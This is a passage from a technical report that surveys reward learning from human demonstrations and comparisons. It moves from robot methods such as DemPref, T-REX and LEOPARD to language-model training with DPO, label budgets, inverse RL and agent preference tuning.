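Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations help most at first and comparisons later, which suggests starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues did this in Atari games, but they used over a thousand comparisons per game, which is a lot to ask of someone teaching a robot one task. Palan and colleagues designed DemPref, short for "demonstrations and preferences", to work with about fifteen comparisons. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, including all the original designers, developed it further in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*.

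DemPref needs so few answers because it assumes more about the reward. A designer supplies a short list of features, such as the gripper's average distance from a goal and its average height above the table. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, so the robot only has to learn the weights w. Because a feature can be any function of a whole trajectory, the reward can depend on the order of events if the designer thinks of a suitable feature, such as the number of times the agent reaches the chest carrying the key.

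### From a demonstration to a belief

The robot keeps a belief b(w), which gives a probability for each possible set of weights. Teaching then takes four steps:

1. The person gives one or more demonstrations, from which the robot forms its first belief.
2. The robot searches for the pair of trajectories that would be most useful to compare, and shows them to the person.
3. The person picks one, and the robot updates its belief.
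4. The robot repeats steps 2 and 3 until no remaining question is worth its cost.

At the start, all weights within a fixed range are equally likely. After n demonstrations the belief is

b₀(w) ∝ exp(β w·(f(τ₁) + … + f(τₙ))),

where ∝ means "is proportional to", f(τ) lists the feature values of a trajectory, and β sets how much the robot trusts the demonstrator. Most of the experiments used β = 0.02, which is very little trust. If one candidate reward gives a demonstration 10 more points than another candidate does, the demonstration makes the first only about 1.2 times as likely relative to the second.

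This is the Boltzmann rule without Z(w), the sum over all possible trajectories that makes maximum-entropy IRL slow to compute. Leaving it out makes the calculation easy, but the calculation then doesn't account for what else the person could have done. If every possible trajectory scores high on some feature, a demonstration counts as evidence that the person wants that feature, even though they couldn't have avoided it.

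Each answer then multiplies the belief by the probability of that answer under the Bradley-Terry model:

b_(i+1)(w) ∝ P(answer | w) × b_i(w).

Comparisons have much more influence than demonstrations here because their formula has no small β to weaken them. A few clear answers can reverse a conclusion drawn from a clumsy demonstration.

### Choosing the question

The first version of DemPref chose questions by volume removal, an established method at the time. Let p₁ and p₂ be the robot's predictions, averaged over its belief, of the chances that the person will pick the first or the second trajectory. Multiplying the belief by the probability of an answer shrinks its total from 1 to p₁ or p₂, before the robot rescales it to add up to 1 again. The expected loss is

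volume removed = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) = 1 − p₁² − p₂².

Since p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, this score is largest when both are ½. The robot therefore looks for questions whose answers it cannot predict. But a pair of identical clips gets the highest possible score, because a person is equally likely to pick either one. Bıyık and colleagues prove this and point out that the robot learns nothing from the answer. The answer halves the probability of every set of weights, and rescaling restores the original probabilities.

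They replaced volume removal with information gain, which also takes into account how sure the person will be:

information gain = H(answer) − the average over w of H(answer | w).

H is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable something is. The first term is high when the robot cannot predict the person's answer, and the second is high when a person with weights w would be unsure which answer to give. The best questions are easy for the person to answer but have answers that are hard for the robot to predict.

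Suppose the robot considers two rewards, P and Q, equally likely.

| Pair of clips | Chance of picking the first if P is true | Chance if Q is true | Volume removed | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| First clip clearly better under both | 95% | 95% | 0.10 | 0 bits |
| Nearly the same | 60% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.03 bits |
| First clip clearly better under P, second under Q | 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |

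Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to learn how fast its owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Volume removal rates three possible questions as equally good, though only one of them is very useful. Asking the owner to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 would split the range in half, but the owner could not tell the two speeds apart.

In simulations with 100 random reward functions per task, information gain learned faster than volume removal on all four tasks. The researchers also asked people 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order. Fifteen people took part in two simulated tasks and twelve in a task with a real robot arm. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks, and in the simulated tasks they also preferred the resulting behaviour. Offering an "about equal" answer helped volume removal, because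 identical clips then lose their advantage, but it still learned more slowly than information gain.

Easy questions can still mislead or confuse people. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) argues that this often happens when questions are chosen purely to help the robot learn. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees the robot propose odd behaviour may conclude that it has not understood something it has already learned.

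Near-ties can also be worth asking about when the goal is a reward model that orders every pair in a dataset correctly, as in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026). A pair with a large difference in reward needs few questions, even if the size of the difference remains uncertain, so the method concentrates on pairs whose order is still uncertain. Near-ties matter less for a robot choosing how to act, because it usually loses little by confusing two options that are almost equally good.

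### Why the demonstrations come first

Bıyık and colleagues prove that demonstrations followed by questions give at least as much information as questions followed by demonstrations. Let D be the demonstrations, A the answers to questions chosen without them, and A* the answers to questions chosen after seeing them. Write I(w; D) for the information that D gives about the weights, and I(w; A | D) for what A adds once the robot has D. Then

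I(w; D) + I(w; A* | D) ≥ I(w; D) + I(w; A | D) = I(w; A) + I(w; D | A).

Starting with demonstrations gives a robot at least as much information as starting with questions. After seeing the demonstrations, the robot could still ask the questions it would have asked first, so its best questions must be at least as informative. Asking those same questions after the demonstrations instead of before doesn't change the total information, because a fixed body of evidence contains the same information in any order.

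The proof assumes that the person would give the same demonstrations before or after the questions, and that each answer depends only on the current question and the person's weights. It also measures information using the robot's model of people, so if that model is wrong, the robot can become more certain without becoming more accurate.

Another assumption is that the robot asks the best possible set of questions. Finding the best sequence is computationally intractable, so DemPref picks one question at a time, and choosing the best question at each step does not always produce the best sequence. The proof is therefore exact for a single question, but Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge they have no guarantee for information gain over a longer series.

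Finally, the demonstrations have to be passive, meaning that the person chooses what to show. If the robot could request a specific demonstration, asking a few questions first might help it decide which one to request.

In simulations on four tasks, with one perfect demonstration and 15 questions, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better than putting it later. Leaving it out made a much bigger difference, especially in the early questions.

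### When to stop asking

The robot subtracts a penalty from the information gain of each question, and stops asking when even the best question scores below zero. The penalty can reflect the person's time or how hard the question is to interpret. Somebody has to decide how many bits of information a minute of the person's time is worth.

The argument for this rule is that several answers together never give more information than the sum of what each would give alone. If no single question would give enough information to justify asking it now, no batch of questions would either. But the argument covers only batches fixed in advance. The rule can stop too early when a question is worth asking mainly because its answer shows what to ask next. In simulations on four tasks, it still stopped close to the best moment.

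### What one demonstration is worth

The simulations measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones. The demonstrations came from a planning program that knew the true reward, and the robot chose its questions by volume removal. One demonstration and 10 queries did as well as the following numbers of queries with no demonstration:

| Task | Queries needed without a demonstration |
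| --- | --- |
| Driving on a motorway | 30 |
| Landing a lunar module | 35 |
| Reaching for a goal with a robot arm | 20 |

One demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 queries. (Both papers describe runs of 25 queries, so it is unclear where the figures of 30 and 35 come from.)

Three demonstrations were better than one for lunar landing and, during the first ten queries, for driving. For reaching with a robot arm, three were worse than one but still better than none. The researchers explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm. Several poor ones lead to a confident but wrong estimate of the weights, which the comparisons then have to correct.

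Palan and colleagues found another use for a poor demonstration, in a method they call iterated correction. The robot shows the demonstration alongside two new trajectories and asks the person to rank all three. The winner replaces the demonstration in the next question, so every question includes at least one reasonable option. When the initial demonstration was poor, 10 of these questions matched about 20 ordinary ones in lunar landing and far more than 25 in driving. When it was good, they matched about 15 in lunar landing and 20 in driving. In a separate test, ranking three trajectories taught the robot as much as picking the best of five.

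### Fifteen people and a robot arm

The keyboard study mentioned at the start of this report tested DemPref on a real robot arm. Fifteen first-time users taught the arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each used both Bayesian IRL with five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 queries. The researchers chose these numbers because a simulated teacher did about equally well with either system. By that measure, four extra demonstrations helped about as much as 15 queries, and each helped much less than the first demonstration did.

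The robot then trained in simulation on each learned reward, and the participants watched the real arm perform in a layout it had not seen. They judged that the DemPref robot did the task better, and said they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). They did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.30), although many had struggled with the keyboard. Several complained about the wait for questions, which took about 45 seconds each to generate, or 11 minutes for all 15.

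With IRL, the arm often did not move towards the goal. The learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the block. In one test layout the block was closer than it had been in training, so the penalty for moving towards the goal outweighed the reward for reaching it. All five demonstrations came from the same layout, so they contained little evidence about how to balance the two aims. The queries came from that layout too, but they could show trajectories that no participant would have demonstrated.

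In the study, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons beat IRL when novices gave the demonstrations. No group used only comparisons, so the study does not show whether comparisons alone would also have beaten IRL. The task was also short, and the designers had already supplied the features that mattered.

More comparisons can make performance worse when the learner lacks a feature that people care about. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), 500 simulated people each gave one demonstration and answered 10 queries. DemPref had only two of the three features that these people cared about. Its performance fell with more answers because it treated choices about the missing feature as choices about the other two. On a long task, the missing feature could easily be an earlier event that nobody thought to record.

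### Aiming questions at what the demonstrations missed

Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop and a colleague may carefully avoid the laptop but pay little attention to the colleague. DemPref would treat the distance kept from the colleague as deliberate, and would use its first questions to correct that mistake. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, try to remove the mistake before asking any questions.

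Their robot first identifies features that vary widely between demonstrations, since the person probably did not attend to them. A language model also judges which features are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple on the table. The robot then keeps what it learned about the features the person controlled well, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. It still chooses questions by information gain, but most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the questions are now mostly about those.

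The researchers tested this in two simulated scenes in which a robot arm carried a utensil or a cup of coffee. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features. Over 20 combinations of neglected features, trajectories from the edited belief scored on average 13.0 per cent higher than those from the standard belief after five queries, and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four queries in one combination. In a test with a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen, the knife still passed much closer after ten standard queries to a cat that the demonstrations had neglected.

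The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. In a study with 12 participants, the edited belief and these explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both worked better than using either alone. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. However, participants did not significantly prefer them, and one was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. The simulations suggest that this difficulty is real. When the teacher had neglected only one feature, explanations helped for the first few queries and then made the results worse, because answers about one feature do not show how to weigh it against the rest.

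The participants gave no demonstrations. A program supplied the same flawed set to everyone, and the researchers told the robot which features it had neglected. The study therefore shows how well people can fill known gaps, but not how well the robot would find gaps in demonstrations given by people.

Merker and colleagues also compared the effort of answering queries with that of 12 people in an earlier study, who had given corrective demonstrations by moving the arm by hand. On a scale from 0 to 100, physical demand was 3.8 for queries and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for queries and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that could be due to chance. Leaving out physical demand narrowed the gap to 20.1 against 22.7. Queries were much less physically demanding, but the study gives no evidence that they took less thought.

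### Turning demonstrations into comparisons

DemPref can combine demonstrations and comparisons because it has only a few weights to learn. When the reward is a neural network, a simple alternative is to rank the demonstrations and treat the ranking as a set of comparisons. T-REX, introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, fits a reward model to the ranking with the Bradley-Terry loss, then trains an agent on that reward with no further human input.

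In the tests on simulated robots, the demonstrations were 1,000-step trajectories from an agent at early stages of its training. The researchers used between 9 and 40 of them, ranked by their true return. To get more training data, they cut 5,000 random pairs of 50-step clips and labelled each clip by the rank of the trajectory it came from. Nine demonstrations have about 363,000 possible orders, so the labels from one ranking of nine contain at most about 18 bits of information, however many clips the researchers cut. The remaining information comes from the demonstrations themselves, which show what changes as the behaviour gets better.

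Agents trained with T-REX often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. Standard IRL could not do this because it fits a reward that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal. T-REX fits a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, and that reward can extrapolate to behaviour better than any of them. A ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, a problem Ng and Russell raised for IRL. People don't have to rank the demonstrations if the learner can watch a beginner improve, because later attempts are usually better.

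Cutting trajectories into clips works well for running, where any 50 steps look much like any other 50. In a long game, it can produce false labels, because the rule marks a clip from the opening of a good game as better than one from the end of a bad game, even though the opening clip may show less progress.

SPLASH, the method that Crowley and colleagues tested on capture the flag, avoids this by comparing whole games. To limit computation, it uses only one time step in 40, which reduces a 750-second game to about 190 snapshots. The researchers ran the cloned policy for 100 games at each of four levels of random noise, then paired games from different levels to get about 256,000 training pairs.

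SPLASH also compares the starts and ends of games. The reward must be higher at the end of a won game than at the start of any game, and lower at the end of a lost game than at the start of any game. This allows the reward to fall when the other team captures a flag. The earlier method D-REX pairs clips so that the better one never starts earlier than the worse one, which teaches the reward model to score later states higher even when a team is losing. A last term smooths the reward between the snapshots. Removing any of these parts made the reward noisier and made it follow the game less closely.

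The comparison labels in this experiment came from noise levels and the score, not from people. SPLASH in this form therefore suits tasks where somebody can keep score but cannot write a reward that guides an agent step by step.

### Learning from everything at once

Brown and colleagues combine rankings and comparisons in a single loss function, in a method called LEOPARD. It treats each demonstration as better than everything the agent has done so far. For a trajectory τ, the model's probability of the person's choice is

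exp(β R(τ)) / (exp(β R(τ)) + the sum of exp(β R(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′ ranked below τ).

This is Jeon and colleagues' formula for a choice from a set of options. LEOPARD uses only trajectories that the agent or the demonstrator has produced, so the sum has few terms. It can also learn from demonstrations of what not to do, by ranking them below the agent's attempts.

The researchers alternated eight times between updating the reward model and training the agent, with 16 runs for each result. All the feedback was synthetic, and the demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward. The first table compares LEOPARD with the usual procedure of deep IRL followed by comparisons, using the same feedback for both. For the usual procedure, it gives the best result over several settings.

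| Task | Feedback | LEOPARD | Deep IRL, then comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half Cheetah (running) | 4 demonstrations, 256 comparisons | 5,650 | 1,540 |
| Cliff Walking (grid world) | 2 demonstrations, 64 comparisons | 670 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | 4 demonstrations, 256 comparisons | −140 | −1,720 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 4 demonstrations, 512 comparisons | 2,630 | −766 |

The usual procedure did worse than using demonstrations alone. Deep IRL scored 849 on Cliff Walking and 1,780 on Ant when trained on twice as many demonstrations and no comparisons. Replacing half of those demonstrations with comparisons in a second stage lost nearly all of that performance. Brown and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained in stages can forget what it learned from the demonstrations. DemPref avoids this problem because its belief always includes the demonstrations as a factor.

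The second table shows LEOPARD's scores with each kind of feedback alone and with half of each.

| Task | Comparisons only | Demonstrations only | Half of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half Cheetah | 4,960 (from 512) | 5,020 (from 8) | 5,650 |
| Cliff Walking | −252 (from 128) | 580 (from 4) | 670 |
| Lunar Lander | −163 (from 512) | −34 (from 8) | −140 |
| Ant | 1,510 (from 1,024) | 3,000 (from 8) | 2,630 |

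Combining demonstrations with comparisons did best on two tasks and demonstrations alone did best on the other two, but none of these leads is clearly larger than the random variation between runs. Eight expert demonstrations did at least as well as 512 to 1,024 comparisons, which would take a person about 40 to 90 minutes. A person could probably record eight runs of a game in that time, but few people could steer a four-legged robot as well as a trained program does.

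LEOPARD also assumes that the demonstrations are better than anything the agent will ever do. The automatic labels in the Atari study relied on a similar assumption, which limited the agent's performance in *Breakout*. T-REX is safer with a weak demonstrator because it ranks demonstrations only against each other.

### Letting the learner choose the kind of feedback

All these methods fix in advance when the person demonstrates and when they compare. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the robot choose both the type of question and the question itself by measuring demonstrations, comparisons and corrections on a single scale of information gain.

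The designer can also set a penalty for each type of feedback, which is important when one type takes much longer than another. Suppose the robot expects 3 bits of information from a demonstration that takes five minutes and 0.2 bits from a comparison that takes five seconds. The demonstration gives 15 times as much information per request, but the comparison gives four times as much per minute. Both figures change as the robot learns, so the better choice may change too. Fitzgerald and colleagues report that the algorithm performed robustly across tasks compared with the best existing methods.

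The proof that demonstrations should come first no longer applies once the robot can request them. Bıyık and colleagues expect the best order to depend on how informative demonstrations and comparisons are and how much effort each takes. For a long task, a robot might start with a full demonstration, use comparisons to find the stage where its attempts go wrong, and then ask the person to demonstrate only that stage.

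## Examples and preferences in training language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is the prompt plus everything written so far, its action is the next token, and the model itself is the policy. Supervised fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on prompts with good answers, raising the probability it gives each token of an answer given the text before it. This is behaviour cloning, and Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) point out in *Escaping the Verifier* that it has cloning's usual weakness, because the model is trained to continue the answers it is given but in use has to continue text it wrote itself.

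An answer to a single question is a weak case of temporally extended behaviour. It may run to hundreds of tokens, but nothing outside the text changes while the model writes, and a judge can read two whole answers before choosing. In a long chain of reasoning, a mistake in the third line may not show until the final answer is wrong. An agent that shops online or looks after a simulated house faces the full problem, because each action changes what it sees next and some actions must come before others, such as opening the fridge before taking out an apple. The key-and-chest task's problem of knowing whether the key has been picked up mostly disappears, because the state contains all the text so far, and the model can see that it picked up the key as long as the record still fits in its context window.

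### Comparisons with and without a reward model

Preference tuning comes in two forms. The older, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the language model to produce answers that score highly under a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of answers. The reward model usually gives one score to a finished answer, so training still has to determine which tokens contributed to it.

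Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. It starts from a known result about training on a reward r with a penalty, of strength α, for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before preference tuning. For a prompt x, the best policy gives an answer y the probability

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / α) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

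r(x, y) = α log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + α log Z(x).

Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between their rewards. The chance that a person prefers answer 1 is then

P₁ = logistic(α × [log(π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))]),

and training adjusts π until it predicts people's choices. Suppose training makes each token of a 200-token answer 5 per cent more probable and leaves the other answer alone. With α = 0.1, the predicted chance that people prefer the first answer rises from 50 to 73 per cent.

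The formula resembles contrastive preference learning, except that it uses the change in each answer's probability relative to the reference model. Training can fit the preferences by lowering the probability of both answers, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) mentions this side effect and a common remedy, adding the fine-tuning loss on the preferred answers.

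### Dividing a budget of labels

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, asked how to divide a fixed number of labels between written examples and comparisons. They did more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school mathematics problems. They used GPT-4o to judge the summaries and helpful answers against reference texts, and standard tests to score the other two tasks.

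Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 items. At each budget, the researchers allocated 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 per cent to examples and the rest to comparisons, then fine-tuned on the examples before running DPO on the comparisons. Within each task, the examples and comparisons came from the same source, either people or a model, so that a difference in source would not affect the result.

Below about 1,000 training items, examples alone worked best. Above that, the best mixtures had a growing share of comparisons, often three for every example. The mix could matter more than the total number of items. On summarising, helpfulness and mathematics, training on 5,000 items, a quarter of them examples, worked about as well as training on 20,000, three-quarters of them examples. In mathematics, however, the best mixture was only modestly better than examples alone.

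The figure of 1,000 marks the point where adding comparisons to examples becomes worthwhile, not where comparisons alone overtake examples. The earlier break-even calculation also gave 1,000, but this is a coincidence because that calculation used made-up values.

### Why comparisons alone start badly

Without any examples, DPO barely improved the smaller models on any task. Larger models eventually improved at summarising and following instructions, but made only modest progress in mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. They fixed the training data at 10,000 items, of which 10, 1 or 0 per cent were examples. In mathematics, using examples for under 10 per cent of the data raised performance by 15 to 20 per cent. The benefit for following instructions grew more gradually.

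To find out why, the researchers read 50 of the model's answers to mathematics problems. The original model often replied with a word or a phrase, even when told to show step-by-step working in a set format. With DPO alone, the model showed some working but did not learn the format, which it did learn from 1,000 examples followed by 9,000 comparisons. The researchers attribute this to DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model, which rarely wrote step-by-step working. Training on a few examples first produces a new reference that already shows its working. Weakening the penalty helped only slightly.

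A second reason may be that when both answers in a pair show their working in the same format, comparing them gives no evidence that the format is good, just as comparing two clips of an accelerating car gives no evidence about acceleration. An example demonstrates the format directly. The theorem that demonstrations should come first rests on a different argument, that the learner can then ask better questions. That argument doesn't apply here because the researchers had fixed the comparisons in advance.

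### What the labels cost

Counting items assumes that an example and a comparison cost the same. For mathematics, Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce both, at a cost of $0.0023 per example and $0.0011 per comparison. At those prices, $10 buys either about 4,300 examples or 1,000 examples and 7,000 comparisons.

For human labels, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per example and $0.67 per comparison. They describe the cost ratio of examples to comparisons as between 1:1 and 2:1, although these figures give 0.75:1 to 1.5:1. The ratio is also rough because the two estimates come from different projects.

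The researchers recalculated their results with an example costing 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.2 times as much as a comparison. At most of these prices, it was still best to buy some examples and then spend most of the budget on comparisons. Spending most of it on examples was best only when the budget was small or examples were much cheaper than comparisons. These prices are all for short texts. On a long agent task, a person needs more time to give a demonstration, but also more time to read two attempts, so the cost ratio could rise or fall.

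### Four examples against 500 comparisons

An older experiment compared the two kinds of label at a much smaller scale, for teaching a model to write like one particular person. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, a method that turns a few examples into many comparisons. DITTO briefly fine-tunes the model on the examples, then has it write its own answers to the same prompts. It labels each example as better than any of the model's answers, and answers from later versions of the model as better than those from earlier versions. It then trains the model on these pairs with DPO, has the improved model write new answers, and repeats the cycle.

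The automatic labels in the Atari study also assumed that the demonstrator was better than the learner. That assumption is safer here, because the aim is to sound like the person who wrote the examples.

With seven texts from each of 20 authors, DITTO won 77 per cent of head-to-head comparisons against the other methods, and plain fine-tuning on the same texts won 65 per cent. GPT-4 judged which text sounded more like the author. In a study where 16 people each supplied four emails and judged the results themselves, DITTO won 69 per cent and plain fine-tuning won 56 per cent.

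One of the researchers then wrote four demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of the model's answers. Training on all 500 pairs did not improve on DITTO when the pairs came from the original model, and still fell short of it when they came from a model already fine-tuned on the four demonstrations. Shaikh and colleagues attribute this to the pairs themselves. If neither email in a pair sounds like the author, the model can learn little about how the author writes from which one was chosen.

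This result comes from one person's labels and 20 test pairs. The 500 pairs also seem to have come from a fixed model, whereas DITTO kept generating new answers as it improved. This difference is important because DITTO's own win rate fell from 70 to 57 per cent when it generated all its answers at the start. In the later budget experiments, examples were also more useful than comparisons when there were few labels, but those results don't show that four examples are generally as useful as more than 500 comparisons.

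### Inferring a reward from text

Plain fine-tuning already contains a form of IRL. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that it is a special case of inverse Q-learning, the method behind the second-placed Minecraft entry of 2021. Their proof uses the fact that adding a token to a text has only one possible result. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, with the weight on variety set to 1,

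log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′),

where V is the long-run value of a state and s′ is the text after adding token a. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The log-probability that a fine-tuned model gives a token is a reward plus a potential-shaping term, and the shaping term does not change which policy is best.

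Using that log-probability as a reward works badly because it is never positive, so extra tokens can only lower the total and the model gains by stopping early. Li and colleagues subtract the log-probability from a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning, so the reward measures what the model learned in the second half of fine-tuning. In one test, they changed a correct calculation of overtime pay to multiply the hourly rate by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little for the other tokens.

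They trained four models further on this reward, using the same 100,000 examples as before. GPT-4o preferred the results to those of plain fine-tuning in 55 to 67 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model and test. Giving the whole reward at the end of the answer usually worked less well, and for one model it did worse than plain fine-tuning. Without the halfway copy, the further training mostly made the models worse.

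Cai and colleagues applied IRL to problems where the examples give an expert's answer but not the reasoning behind it. Fitting such examples exactly would mean summing the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that could lead to each answer, which is as infeasible as listing every trajectory in a long task. Instead, the model writes its own reasoning and answer. The same network then acts as a critic, comparing that answer with the expert's and either picking the one it judges to be the expert's or declaring a tie. The model is rewarded when the critic picks its answer, and rewarded less for a tie, while the critic is rewarded for being right.

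The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. For poetry, GPT-5 compared the model's poems with the expert's.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
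| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| DPO, expert answers preferred to the model's | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| IRL | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an automatic check | 57.7% | 66.2% | Not possible |

IRL clearly beat fine-tuning on all three. In Countdown, the IRL model learned to try a combination and backtrack when the result was too high, which the fine-tuned model did not do. The model in the DPO row was trained on pairs much like DITTO's, renewed over three rounds, and did no better than fine-tuning. Pairing examples with a model's own answers may therefore help more with imitating a person's style than with reasoning.

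On mathematics, part of IRL's advantage may come from having the expert's final answers to match. A critic can't distinguish a correct final answer from the expert's identical one, so training rewards the model for correct answers. Even on poetry, which has no correct answer to match, IRL won about four times as often as fine-tuning, though it lost to the expert in most comparisons.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning to train a critic to separate good reasoning from bad. The good set contains the expert's reasoning and any attempt by the model that reaches the expert's answer. The bad set contains the model's attempts that reach a different answer and expert reasoning with errors inserted by the researchers. Both sets include text by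 the expert and the model, which makes it harder for the critic to rely on style.

The researchers compared inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with fine-tuning on three models and three sets of questions, and IRL did better in seven of the nine combinations. On grade-school mathematics, it raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 70.1 to 85.8 per cent. Both losses were with Llama 3.1 8B. In one of them, a test of mixed academic subjects, the model scored 43.3 per cent with IRL and 47.2 with fine-tuning. The count of seven somewhat favours IRL, because the researchers tried three versions of the reward and counted the best in each combination.

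These versions scored every token, every fifteenth token or only the last. Scoring only the last token worked best in seven of the nine combinations. Scoring every token brought Qwen2.5 7B down to 38.4 per cent on grade-school mathematics, although Li and colleagues had found token-by-token rewards better. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues fixed their reward before training on it, whereas this critic kept changing along with the model. The learned reward also identified the first wrong step in reasoning with up to 86.1 per cent accuracy, and using it to choose the best of 16 answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points.

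### Agents that act over many steps

Comparing single steps instead of whole trajectories makes it clearer which step mattered, but it requires finding out where each step leads. In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested comparisons of whole trajectories, single steps and short groups of actions. Their agents did household chores in a text-based simulation, shopped online and queried databases.

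Every agent was first trained to imitate expert trajectories from GPT-4o. To compare whole trajectories, the trained agent attempted the same tasks, and the expert's trajectory counted as better whenever the agent earned a lower final reward. To compare single steps, the agent took over partway through an expert trajectory and finished the task, and its ending was compared with the expert's. To compare groups of steps, GPT-4o divided each expert trajectory into subtasks, such as finding an object, and the agent tried each subtask from the same starting point. Five further attempts from the end of each group were used to estimate how much that group had helped.

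| Training | Average, 1.5 billion parameters | Average, 7 billion | Chores in unfamiliar settings, 7 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | 52.0 | 60.9 | 73.6% |
| Whole-trajectory comparisons | 55.4 | 63.5 | 77.9% |
| Single-step comparisons | 55.5 | 63.8 | 78.1% |
| All three kinds of comparison | 59.4 | 67.3 | 84.1% |

Comparing whole trajectories and comparing single steps each added about three points to cloning, with no real difference between the two. Adding comparisons of groups raised the score by about four more. When the researchers removed each kind of comparison in turn, performance fell most without the groups. The order of training also contributed. The full method began with short groups in which the better attempt was obvious, and mixing all the groups from the start instead lowered the larger model's average by 2.5 points.

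Single steps did much better in *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026), which selected them differently. At each step of an expert trajectory, the method samples four possible next actions from the agent. It discards any that match the expert's and uses the most likely of the rest as the rejected action, so the agent learns from a mistake it would probably have made. The agent never carries out the rejected action, so this stage needs no environment. The method also shows the agent each decision in several formats to keep it from learning to prefer one way of writing commands.

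The table gives results for a model with 9 billion parameters. In the shop task, an agent serves a simulated customer over many turns. The web task tests single actions on real websites.

| Training | Shop tasks completed | Web steps correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | 21.7% | 45.6% |
| Cloning with several formats | 23.8% | 52.4% |
| Whole-trajectory comparisons | 20.9% | 56.8% |
| Single-step comparisons with several formats | 41.4% | 64.4% |
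| Reinforcement learning on the agent's own attempts | 40.0% | Not run |

Cloning with several formats is the fair baseline for the single-step method, which still scored almost 18 points higher on the shop task. The poor result for the whole-trajectory method is less reliable because it varied by about 12 points between runs. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the whole-trajectory method scored 32.6 per cent on the shop task, compared with 20.4 for cloning and 38.5 for the single-step method.

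The cold-start problem is worse for agents. On a separate test of tool use, Chen and Yuille's method scored zero without the initial cloning, because the agent drifted into writing commands that the testing program could not read. With the initial cloning, the method used a quarter of the expert trajectories and matched cloning that used several formats and all the trajectories.

Neither experiment used human comparisons. Chen and Yuille's pairs all came from expert trajectories and the agent's own guesses, while Gao and colleagues also used the final reward from the environment. The experiments therefore show that agents learn more from demonstrations when they also see what to avoid, but not how many human judgements would replace a demonstration.

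Single-step pairs also assume that the expert's action is better than any alternative. An expert who always collects wood before iron would teach the agent that starting with iron is a mistake, even if both orders work. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) adds that the approach is not viable when the expert often fails. Chen and Yuille train their agent only on situations the expert reached. They rewrite some histories to include an error and its correction, but acknowledge that tasks needing much exploration may still require practice in the environment.

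### When a program can check the result

When a program can check whether an answer is right, it can supply the reward without examples or comparisons. In the usual method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, the program scores each one, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Cai and colleagues credit reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics and competitive programming, with much of the recent progress in reasoning.

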